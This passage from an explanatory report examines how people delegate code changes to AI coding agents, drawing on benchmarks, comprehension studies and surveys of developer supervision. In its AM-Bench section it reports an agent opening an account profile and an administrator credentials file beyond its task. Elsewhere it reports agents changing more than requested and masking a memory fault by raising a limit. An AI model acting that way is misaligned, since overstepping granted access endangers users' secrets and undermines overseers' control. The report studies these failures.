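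The agents also worked without human feedback, so the results apply to a person who hands over a request and comes back to a finished change, as the developer of k10s did. They do not show how many of the omissions a person could have fixed along the way, as the developer at iximiuz Labs did.

### The right file and the wrong fix

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) recorded which files agents opened during 287 searches of real codebases. In 27% to 35% of the searches, the agents opened none of the files they needed. Even finding the right file does not ensure that an agent puts the change in the right place, as the software engineer Adam Wespiser found in April 2026.

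Wespiser had watched an agent fail on a very large codebase at work and wanted to know why. Wespiser tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21 bugs that had already been fixed in Jenkins, a program of about 2 million lines that automatically builds and tests other software. For each bug, Wespiser restored the code from before the fix, added the developers' new test, confirmed that the test failed and asked Claude to repair the bug. Claude fixed 12 bugs from the bug report alone and 13 when it also had a full description and the exact files to change.

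One of the failures involved Jenkins, which distributes jobs over many machines. A function called updateComputerList checked the rules for keeping each machine running, even for machines that had not changed. If an administrator edited one of 500 machines, the function would make 500 checks when only one was needed. Claude looked for a place inside the function to add a guard, a condition that skips unnecessary work.

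No guard could work there, because the function had no information about which machine had changed. The code that called the function had that information, so the correct fix was to have it pass in a list of the changed machines as a new input. To see this, a programmer has to look beyond the function and work out which part of the system has the information, which takes architectural understanding that the file name alone does not provide.

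In another case, Jenkins let people delete a build (one run of a job) while it was still running. Claude added a check to the command people type to delete a build, but the check belonged in the underlying delete operation, which every route to deletion uses, just as the shop's discount belonged in the order service. Here it would have helped to say in ordinary words that nobody may delete a running build by any route.

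The third failure Wespiser describes involved access tokens with an expiry date. Claude wrote the expiry logic but did not connect it to the code that receives requests from the web page, so Jenkins silently ignored any expiry date a user entered. A person who cannot read code could discover this by creating a token that expires in a minute and trying to use it after two minutes.

Wespiser repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, giving it only the bug reports. It fixed 13 bugs and failed to fix the same eight as the first model. Wespiser concludes that better models will not remove this kind of failure, but 21 bugs in one project and two models from one company are too little evidence to establish that. Wespiser proposes writing down the reasons for architectural decisions and keeping the documentation current. That may well help people, but in the PACE-Bench experiment, documentation about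 the codebase made no measurable difference to the agent.

### Do agents ask about what is missing?

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents ask for requirements they lack. It used 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or reporting on a website's access log, so few resemble a change to a large codebase. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were missing or ambiguous. The context includes which data to use, and the constraints include which data and operations are off limits. Five models ran in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

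| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Finished it within the constraints | Asked for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

An agent often cannot continue without a goal, and it asked for clarification in almost a third of the runs that lacked one. Leaving out the constraints doesn't make the task harder to finish, so the agent has little reason to stop. In one task, GLM-5.3 had to create a storage area. It succeeded in all three runs with the constraints and all three without them, but in every run without them it also opened an account profile and a file of administrator credentials.

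The zero in the table is a harsh score, because the agents had to obey constraints that nobody had told them. But people who delegate work often leave rules unstated. A rule about where code belongs, such as the shop's rule that only the order service calculates prices, resembles these constraints because the feature works even when the rule is broken. AM-Bench did not test rules about code structure, so this is an analogy, but it fits what happened in k10s.

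Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, so they estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that asked with the average result for the complete version of the same task. By this estimate, asking would have raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. The second figure is low because agents asked in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints. About 65% of the runs that asked would have succeeded, which accounts for the 3.2 points.

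How often an agent asks for clarification depends heavily on the program the model runs in. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of tasks with incomplete requests when it ran in NullClaw, and in 3% when it ran in OpenClaw. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the constraints first, then the goal, then the context, because agents are least likely to ask about constraints.

Training can also improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that leading models recovered only a fraction of their usual performance on incomplete tasks when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for help. Some were confident in a wrong belief and didn't notice that information was missing, while others noticed their uncertainty but still made errors. After training that rewarded well-chosen questions, a mid-sized model asked better questions and completed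 more tasks.

### How much the answers help

An agent's questions help a great deal when the person knows the answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on freelance jobs on Upwork to build new software, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a client, played by a language model that had the complete requirements, before building the software with no further contact. It was instructed to ask about important details, which removes much of the problem that AM-Bench found.

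GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test for 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 for 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 for 60%. The weakest of the nine models scored 39%. Li and colleagues also tested two of the smaller models without any questions, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
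| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Some of the remaining gap came from questions the agents didn't ask, and some from answers they misunderstood. Across the nine models, the agents misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. A person can catch these mistakes with little effort by asking the agent to restate the requirements before it writes any code.

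Real clients, however, do not know all their requirements at the start. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, presumably because some only occurred to the client as the work took shape, and one round of questions at the beginning would have missed those.

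SWE-Clar also gives little information about placement. The agents could organize the code as they liked, and the tests checked only its behavior. An agent working on the shop's code can violate an existing structure, which a freelancer starting a new project doesn't have.

### Questions a person cannot answer

Unlike the client in SWE-Clar, a sales manager cannot answer every relevant question. If an agent asks whether the discount belongs in the checkout component, the order service or a shared module, the manager can only guess or tell the agent to decide.

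Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions users can answer. They took 500 bug reports and feature requests from real software projects and had GPT-5 rewrite them with some information removed. Before starting work, the agent could question a simulated user who knew only what the original report contained. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the original report but missing from the shortened one.

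Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or do, such as the text of an error message, the Python version, or the output of a command. Unanswerable ones were about the software's internal workings, such as the order in which its components process a request. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. The rest were about information the user did not have or had already given.

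On a set of 250 tasks, the agent solved 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the full report. GPT-5's questions, about five per task, raised the rate to 35.6%. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to favour questions that were useful and answerable, and the rate reached 36.8% with three questions per task. When they left answerability out of the training, the rate fell to 24.4%, only slightly above the rate without questions.

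These results probably overstate how well a user who cannot read code would do. Many people who report faults in programming tools are programmers, and their original reports sometimes suggest which function to change. The simulated user could pass that suggestion on to the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues accept that a real user may know less or more than the report contains. The agent that did the work also used a 2025 model, so the success rates matter less than the difference between the two kinds of question.

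In *SWE-Journey*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how much the user knew. A language model played four kinds of user, based on patterns in recorded coding sessions, and each asked 13 models for the same 30 long series of changes. The finished code passed 78.5% of the tests for the requested functions when the simulated user was a software architect, 35.6% with a new developer, 30.5% with a product manager and 23.0% with someone who could not code. When the simulated non-coder accepted a stage as complete, the code passed only 20.2% of these tests.

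This difference is much bigger than the one between occupations in Anthropic's usage study, where people chose their own tasks and a classifier judged success. In SWE-Journey, the simulated users all had the same tasks, and tests measured the result. But they also differed in how precisely they spoke and how they checked the work, so the gap is not due to knowledge of code alone. The architect exchanged about 26 messages per session with the agent, almost twice as many as the non-coder.

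Simulated users are also an uncertain guide because they can be more helpful than real ones, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. The researchers introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as accepting broken work. Three existing methods of checking simulated users each detected only five or six of the faults.

Still, the new developer, who knew something about programming, did only a little better than the product manager, while the architect did more than twice as well. If the simulation is at all realistic, a user's knowledge of how the system fits together helps an agent more than a beginner's ability to follow code.

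Deng and colleagues also gave 11 of the models all the requirements at once, without a conversation. These models did worse than when they worked with the architect but better than with any other user. A person who cannot discuss the code may therefore get better results by writing out everything the software should do before the agent starts. Models that asked more questions did not always do better. Claude Opus 5 sought the user's input in 55% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, but they passed almost the same share of the tests. The models asked the fewest questions of a user who had clear requirements but little knowledge of code, partly because that user could not have answered questions about the code.

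When a person can't answer a technical question, an agent can often ask about a consequence of the decision instead. The shop's manager may not know which component should calculate the discount, but can say whether customers should pay the same price on the phone app and whether the percentage is likely to change. If the answers are yes, both favor calculating the discount in the order service. To decide how to store prices, the agent could ask whether customers will sort products by price and whether any product has no fixed price. A yes to both suggests storing prices as numbers and recording "on request" separately.

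An agent can answer other questions without a person's help. For example, it can read the code that calls updateComputerList to check whether that code has information about which machines have changed. A user who knows nothing about Jenkins could still prompt that search by asking, "Which part of the program already has the information this fix needs?"

Some tools choose or phrase the questions automatically. *CONTRA* (2026) has an agent write programs based on different possible answers, runs them, and keeps a question only if the answer changes the program's behaviour. This spares the user many pointless questions, and in tests with four models it identified the important ones better than the methods it was compared with. But it could also discard a question about where code should go, such as whether to keep a discount rule in one place or copy it into two, because both versions behave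 the same today.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that asks the user yes/no questions about design decisions. It keeps the answers in an editable list and turns each one into tests. Suppose it asked the sales manager, "Should the website and the phone app always charge the same price?" and the manager said yes. The assistant could then write a test that places the same order through both and compares the totals. The test would pass even if the agent had made two copies of the discount rule. But if somebody later raised the discount to 15% in only one copy, the test would fail before any customer paid the wrong price.

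## A student experiment: what people understand of code an agent wrote for them

A person can answer an agent's questions about a program's structure only if they know how the program works. Programmers used to pick up much of that knowledge by writing the code, and researchers mostly assumed they did. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* notes that none of 95 earlier comprehension experiments measured how well people understood their own code.

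*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 54 computing students understood the code for a small web game that each of them had built. Students with a coding agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than students who had to write the code themselves, but they understood less of their code.

### Two ways to build a game

The game was a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a whole row or column. Students had 50 minutes.

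The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. One was Aider, an open-source agent that edited the student's files and showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that had no access to the student's code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so those students had to write the game or adapt the snippets by hand. None of the students knew they would be tested afterward.

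Each student then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the excerpts quoted in the questions. A language model wrote the questions from templates, and the researchers found few errors in the samples they checked.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
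| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

With the four kinds weighted equally, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users 84%. Balepur and colleagues report an effect size above 0.8, which means the group averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user did better than about 79% of the agent users.

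The biggest gap was on the second question, where guessing would give 50%, so agent users barely recognised their own code. This gap is probably the least important, because a programmer who forgets what a line looks like can open the file. Not knowing what a piece of code is for is more serious, because people use that knowledge to decide where the next change belongs.

The groups did equally well on the last question, which comes closest to testing whether people can predict side effects. In one version, participants had to say what would happen if the game's status line got a new label in the page while the JavaScript still looked for the old one. The correct answer was that the status line would stop updating. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

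### Extending the game by hand

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a reset button, colours for the symbols and a new way to win by occupying all four corners. Everyone used the chatbot this time, so those who had used the agent earlier had to work on the code it had written themselves.

Agent users scored 3.8 points higher out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. They also started from better games. A student whose first game did not place symbols on the board had to fix that before earning any points for colouring them.

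Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these influences. In the model, the better starting game added 17.7 points for the agent users, and their weaker comprehension subtracted 20.4. A remaining difference of 6.5 points in their favour was too uncertain to interpret. Without the head start, their 3.8-point lead becomes a deficit of about 14 points (3.8 − 17.7). The researchers did not assign comprehension at random, so some other difference between the students may explain part of the loss attributed to weaker comprehension.

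### What the finished game concealed

Before the task, the students took a 12-question quiz on the three languages that web pages use. Among chatbot users, those with higher scores built better games. Among agent users, scores did not predict the quality of the game, because nearly everyone's game was good. In both groups, students with higher scores understood the code better.

The agent made up for students' lack of skill in building the game, but not in understanding its code. The finished games didn't show which students knew what the code did. Anthropic's usage study also measured what people got done, so it could miss the same kind of difference.

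How students prompted the agent also mattered. Most of their prompts (79%) copied the game's requirements. The 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. Nine students sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms, for example by naming the page element where a message should appear, and they averaged 74%. The two groups had similar quiz scores, so existing skill does not explain the gap. Students who name the element have already worked out part of the solution, a step they can skip by pasting the requirement.

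Scores followed a similar pattern when students were grouped by how they accepted edits. If a student sent another prompt without deciding on the pending edits, the software accepted them automatically. The six students who sometimes let this happen averaged 62%, while the seven who sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. The file-by-file group had done better on the background quiz, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Even that group averaged less than the chatbot users.

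These comparisons involve few people, and the same student often appears in more than one group. Students who cared about the code may have both reviewed it more closely and remembered it better, so making a careless user click on every file might achieve little.

Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups these ratings matched the test scores fairly well. They still preferred the agent, though one wished it had "made me understand where code is supposed to go".

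The participants were students using a now-old model to work on a small program that was new to all of them. A newer agent would probably build the game more reliably, but that would give people even less reason to look at the code. A large project also has much more for a person to forget or never learn than this game, whose main file has about 125 lines.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who use AI learn a tool they may need again. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that saw their code and would write the whole solution if asked.

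The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, while the others averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The effect size was 0.74. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because engineers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. Anyone who checks an agent's work also needs to be able to find errors.

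Some engineers learned a lot while using AI. Four had the assistant write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions about the result. They took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. Four who kept asking the assistant to find or fix their errors were the slowest and scored lowest (31 minutes, 24%). With groups this small, one person can change an average a lot, and the engineers chose their own methods. Still, asking follow-up questions takes only a few minutes, so it is worth trying.

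Asking for explanations did not help in the student experiment. The six students who did so averaged 64%, slightly below those who copied requirements. One of their requests for an explanation was "First, explain the whole project", which is much broader than a question about code the agent has just written. That may explain why the two studies' results differ, but neither study tested it.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people have to think to compose questions and an agent requires fewer questions. The student experiment is consistent with this, but nobody has compared using an agent, a chat assistant and no AI on the same task.

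### Changing a codebase of 35,000 lines

People who delegate changes usually start from existing software. Anderson, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe*, gave ten advanced students with some industry experience an unfamiliar codebase of 35,000 lines in 227 files and asked them to repair its user registration, which meant changing five files. Only half the students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Afterwards, the researchers rated each student's understanding from their answers to questions and a sketch of the system.

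| Understanding | Succeeded with ChatGPT | Succeeded without |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Medium | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Low | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, and finishing the task may have improved some participants' understanding. But the recordings show how understanding affected the work.

The participant who had low understanding and used ChatGPT delegated most of the coding and made good progress at first. When errors appeared, the participant described the problem to ChatGPT using a mistaken idea of how the web page connected to the rest of the system. ChatGPT's suggestions relied on the same mistake, so they did not help.

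Another participant could not see how two functions should connect and pasted a snippet into ChatGPT. ChatGPT misidentified which layer of the program the snippet belonged to and recommended calling it directly. The participant made the change, considered that part finished and later spent an hour on the resulting error. They asked about the error in several ways, but every question was based on the same misunderstanding.

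A third participant avoided a similar mistake. ChatGPT proposed changing an existing data definition without having all the definitions in the project. The participant looked through the code before accepting, supplied the missing ones and eventually got a correct answer.

Current agents would avoid some of this trouble because they can search all 227 files themselves instead of depending on what someone pastes. But they still receive the person's beliefs along with the request. Someone who is unsure of the cause can just report what they saw, such as "registration shows this error", and ask the agent to diagnose it.

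The fastest participant did not use AI. This person tried the existing registration form, then followed its data through the program, and finished in 29 minutes. The fastest ChatGPT user took 48 minutes.

Two studies of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can also work as an agent, also looked at existing code. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) found that 24 developers took 61.7% less time on average with Copilot's agent than with a version that only answered questions. The developers' code was not significantly more correct with the agent, and they moved from working with the tool to passively supervising it.

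In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers used Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase. For eight of them, performance and understanding matched. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and one explained it well but passed few tests. The kinds of developers who most often asked the agent to check its work also spent the least time testing it themselves.

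### Does the loss matter?

Programmers call one form of this loss "comprehension debt", the studying that people put off when they accept code they do not understand, and that somebody may have to do later. "Cognitive debt" usually refers to people's thinking and skills, which may weaken when a tool does the work for them. Kosmyna and colleagues used the term in the title of a 2025 study of essay writing with ChatGPT. The terms overlap, but the student experiment mainly concerns comprehension debt, and the Trio experiment is closer to cognitive debt.

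Debt of either kind is harmless if nobody has to make up for it later. Balepur and colleagues accept that finishing quickly may be enough for a personal project built for fun, and Merino's to-do module is a good example. The experiment's extension task forced students to make up for the debt at once by taking the agent away, whereas most people would keep the agent and ask it to add the reset button.

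Understanding therefore matters for delegation if people who understand less give worse instructions for the next change or miss more problems. None of these experiments measured either effect directly. Professional developers do worry about losing track of their code, and an older argument about programming gives reason to think they might be right.

### Naur: the program lives in its programmers

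In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a programmer's main product is a "theory" of the code rather than the code itself. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

For a program, this means knowing which part of the real world each piece of code deals with and why the code is written as it is. It also means being able to fit in a new demand by seeing how it resembles something the program already does. Naur thought no set of rules could capture this sense of resemblance, any more than it could capture how people recognise a face.

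Suppose the online shop's order service already handles vouchers and never allows two reductions on one order. Someone with the theory sees that 10% off for returning customers is like a voucher applied automatically, and reuses the code that handles vouchers. Someone without it writes a separate discount, so both reductions apply, and a returning customer with a 20% voucher pays €57.60 for an €80 basket instead of €64.

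Naur's main evidence came from a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend for a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the code, full documentation and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major proposals, they ignored facilities described at length in the documentation and instead suggested patches that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help, and after about ten years the additions had made the original structure useless.

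Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may still run and produce useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

On this view, software delegated without understanding may be dead from the day it first works. k10s fits this well, since its developer eventually discarded the code and started again. Naur would also expect little from instruction files, because they are another kind of documentation.

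Naur did not consider whether a machine could hold the theory. An agent starts a session much as the second compiler group did, with the code and any documents, but it often cannot consult the people who wrote the code. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can struggle to understand code. In k10s, Claude could explain the architecture but could not restructure it, so it had only part of what Naur meant by a theory. If agents become able to rebuild the rest of the theory whenever they need it, it will matter much less whether the owner understands the code.

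### Goedecke: nobody understands a large system anyway

The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks Naur went too far. In his essay *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, he accepts that people on stable teams can completely understand small codebases. But large companies have systems that no person or team could keep in mind, and engineers change them every day with a theory that is partly wrong.

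Goedecke also rejects the advice to start again. A large system with users contains thousands of odd cases that even a team familiar with it could not reproduce from scratch. Successful rewrites replace one isolated piece at a time, which requires changing the old system first. Teams regularly revive abandoned code, as Goedecke has done, by understanding one path through the program from end to end, then making careful changes outward from it.

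Naur and Goedecke disagree partly because they are discussing programs of different sizes. One of Naur's large programs had 200,000 lines, while Goedecke is thinking of systems with tens of millions. Goedecke accepts that rewriting a program of Naur's size may be fairly straightforward, especially with existing tests. A small web shop or a dashboard like k10s is much closer in size to Naur's examples, so its owner can realistically hope to understand or replace it.

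Goedecke treats a good theory of the code as one benefit among several. Companies already give up some of that theory when they use outside libraries, install security updates or let staff change jobs. Goedecke thinks AI makes a detailed theory harder to build, but a partial one quicker to get and easier to use. The study by Anderson and colleagues slightly supports this, since the only people in its medium-understanding group who succeeded had ChatGPT.

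For delegation, this means a person need not understand a whole codebase before changing part of it. But Goedecke is defending competent engineers who read code, make an educated guess and deal with the consequences. The argument does not cover someone who only tries out the result, because those engineers partly understand the code, while an owner who has not read it may not understand it at all.

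Goedecke's way of reviving old code suggests what such an owner could learn first. The shop's manager could ask the agent to trace one order from the "buy" button to the card payment, naming each part of the system the order passes through and what that part may change. The manager could then place one test order on the website and another in the phone app, and check that each step happened as described. If the app uses different code to calculate the price, the manager has found where the next discount could go wrong.

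## Supervision in practice: what professional developers check, and two tools for seeing structural change

Experienced developers can read what an agent writes, so what they choose to check shows where they think a person is needed. Three studies examined these choices. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) draws on 45-minute observations of 13 developers working with agents and a survey of 99 others. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) draws on observations of 19 developers, diagrams they drew of their routines, and a later analysis of 102 Reddit discussions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use agents.

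Researchers observed only 32 people at work, all of whom had picked their own tasks and knew someone was watching. The rest of the evidence is what developers say they do. Huang's survey went to people active in AI projects on GitHub, and only 6% replied.

### Planning before any code

Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers. Two were only debugging, and the other 11 all controlled the design of what they were building. Eight of those wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

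One of them wanted to let people score text annotations from 1 to 4 by pressing a key. In the prompt, the developer described this behaviour, told the agent to add an optional "quality" field to two existing data types, and named the function that should handle the keys. The prompt ended with an instruction to do only the first step. The developer had decided how to represent the data and where much of the code would go before the agent started writing.

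Park and colleagues found that such a plan also serves as the agent's instructions, so developers revise it, often with the agent's help, until they are satisfied. On Reddit, developers described adding what the agent must leave alone and a one-line test of when it is finished. One of them lists the files the agent may change, the behaviour to expect and what it must not touch. For the shop's discount, the technical lead could write this without opening a file: "Change only the order service. Leave the delivery charge alone. The work is finished when a returning customer with an €80 basket pays €77 on both the website and the phone app."

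Some developers then rely too much on the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that several judged an agent's work by how good its plan looked. They assumed the agent had followed the plan, which is much easier to check than code. But an approved plan shows only what the agent intended. One of Park's participants said that a plan can't include everything the developer means, and that the agent's guesses about the rest become visible only in the finished work.

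Planning may also be less common than these studies suggest. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 recorded sessions in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. Park and colleagues asked for tasks with a clearly defined goal, which are the easiest to plan. Many of the recorded sessions may have been small jobs that needed no plan.

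### Small steps and watching for drift

Huang's participants gave the agent a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

They were also selective about what they delegated. In the survey, 33 developers said agents were suitable for small, simple tasks, and one said they were unsuitable. For business logic and other work that needs domain knowledge, two said agents were suitable and 15 said they were unsuitable. These opinions date from late 2025, and better models may have changed some of them.

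While the agent works, some developers read its reasoning and watch the files change. Others plan the next task, and one of Park's participants watches YouTube. In Wu's survey, 57% said they watch the output and step in when necessary. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command.

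In recorded sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its response on about half of all prompts. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users usually have to start corrections themselves.

Someone who knows what they want can notice when the agent has misunderstood the request. To notice when the agent has changed too much, they also need an idea of which parts of the code the request should have affected.

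### Reading the diff and running the program

Nine of Huang's 13 participants carefully reviewed every change the agent made. All nine were working within their own expertise. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour with some suspicion. One example was refusing to let the agent install extra packages. The last participant, also working in unfamiliar code, wrote the changes himself and used the agent to explain the architecture.

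So the people who delegated unfamiliar work read the least code. This is understandable, since unfamiliar code takes the longest to read and the reader learns the least from it, but it makes them the most likely to miss faults that don't show on the screen. Despite the paper's title, these three were close to vibe coding, except that they distrusted the results.

Of the 12 participants whose agents produced code, ten also ran the program or its tests, and two relied only on the diff.

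Respondents to Wu's 2026 survey reported looser supervision. 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code, and 56% inspect diffs. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce, and half said they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The two studies recruited different people, so comparing them can't show whether habits have slipped since 2025. A company's own review records would be better evidence.

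### Approving commands

Agents often ask for permission before they run a command or open a sensitive file, and the effects of these actions may never appear in a diff. Suppose the shop's agent finishes the discount and asks to delete the test orders it created, but the command would run on the real database. If the developer approves the command, the shop loses 5,000 real orders, and the diff shows only the few lines changed for the discount.

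Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, reading passwords and other secrets, and connecting to outside services. They found that 64% of developers often approved at least one kind without looking closely. The share was 61% among careful code reviewers and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could be chance. But developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds, including destructive commands, without looking closely.

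Developers who knew about the risks tended to review less carefully. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. People who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven actions.

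Some of these approvals are harmless because the developer already knows the command. But the pattern looks more like habit than judgement. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave an agent, while differences between activities, such as documentation and security, explained 2%.

Restricting what the agent can access is more dependable than reading each request, and 53% of respondents said they restrict access. An agent that has only a copy of the shop's database cannot delete the real orders, whatever the manager approves. Setting this up requires knowing that the real database exists and that the agent could reach it, which is less knowledge than judging every command requires.

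### Which habits have measured effects

None of the three studies tested whether these habits lead to better software, which Park and colleagues say still needs research. Planning first is popular, but the evidence for it here comes from developers' own accounts, as does the evidence for approving commands closely. Baumann's records show that people often interrupt agents, but not how much this helps.

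The indirect evidence for small steps is mixed. Models followed instructions better in SWE-IF when the instructions were split up, but the size of a change hardly mattered in PACE-Bench. Neither measured whether developers find small changes easier to check.

The only evidence for reading diffs is a hint, from a few people in the student experiment, that those who accept edits file by file understand more of their code. The experiment did not count the faults people caught by reading diffs.

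### What experienced developers worry about

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the codebase. Ten mentioned security flaws, and nine mentioned agents working from outdated or incorrect information. Even so, few wanted to supervise constantly, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones.

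The survey was groundwork for Hedwig, an agent that uses a developer's past decisions to learn when it should ask. One test compared Hedwig with Claude Code on 11 operations, using a simulated cautious developer. Another model judged that four of the changes needed approval. Hedwig paused for all four, plus two that did not need it. Claude Code had the developer's preferences in its instruction file and paused for only two of the four.

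Birgitta Böckeler's *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) describes which faults take experience to find, which the survey didn't cover. Böckeler has programmed for more than 20 years and had used agents for several months, almost entirely on existing code. Böckeler sorted the agents' mistakes by how far the effects spread.

| How far it spreads | Example | What it takes to notice |
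|---|---|---|
| The developer's own time | The agent misdiagnoses a failed build and changes the wrong settings | The failure is obvious, but experience helps to end the search early |
| The team, within weeks | The program runs out of memory, so the agent raises the limit without asking why | Recognizing that the fix hides the cause |
| The team, within weeks | The agent misunderstands a requirement | Attention, with no special programming experience |
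| Whoever maintains the code, months later | The agent builds a screen component that the project already has | Knowing what the codebase contains |

Böckeler's experience mattered most for the last group, because the software works and the problems appear only when somebody has to change it. Other examples were redundant tests that all fail after one small edit, and a component that receives a value it could look up itself. Most of the placement errors described in earlier sections belong to this group.

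This is one developer's account from March 2025, when agents were much weaker, but the last group has not disappeared. In Wu's 2026 survey, 65% of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, and 41% said agents often over-engineered their solutions.

### Vibe-GUIDE: a live graph of the codebase

If the hardest faults to notice are in how the parts of a program fit together, showing those parts might help. Vibe-GUIDE puts a graph of the project beside the chat with the agent. A language model reads the code and divides it into at most about eight modules, grouped by function rather than by folder. Labelled arrows show how the modules work together. A module blinks while the agent is reading or editing it, and stays highlighted afterwards if the agent changed it. The user can open a module for more detail or request a change from there.

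The graph might show the shop's website checkout, phone app and order service. If the agent put the discount in the web page, the graph would highlight the checkout but not the order service. The technical lead would see the problem at once, and the manager might at least ask how the phone app would get the discount.

Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested the tool in *Vibe-GUIDE* by randomly assigning 16 people to use either it or the same interface without the graph. The participants were 20 to 30 years old, had a median of 5.5 years of programming experience, and nearly all used AI coding tools several times a day. Everyone made three changes to Python-Markdown, a program that converts simple formatted text into web pages. Each change built on the one before, had a 15-minute limit and came with acceptance tests. Afterwards, participants answered questions about the code. They could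 still look through the project and, if they had it, the graph, but could not ask the agent for help.

| Median result | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had requested (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Understanding of a feature they had not changed (out of 5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| All points for relationships between parts (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| All points for exact code locations (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
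| Extra minutes on the later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 |

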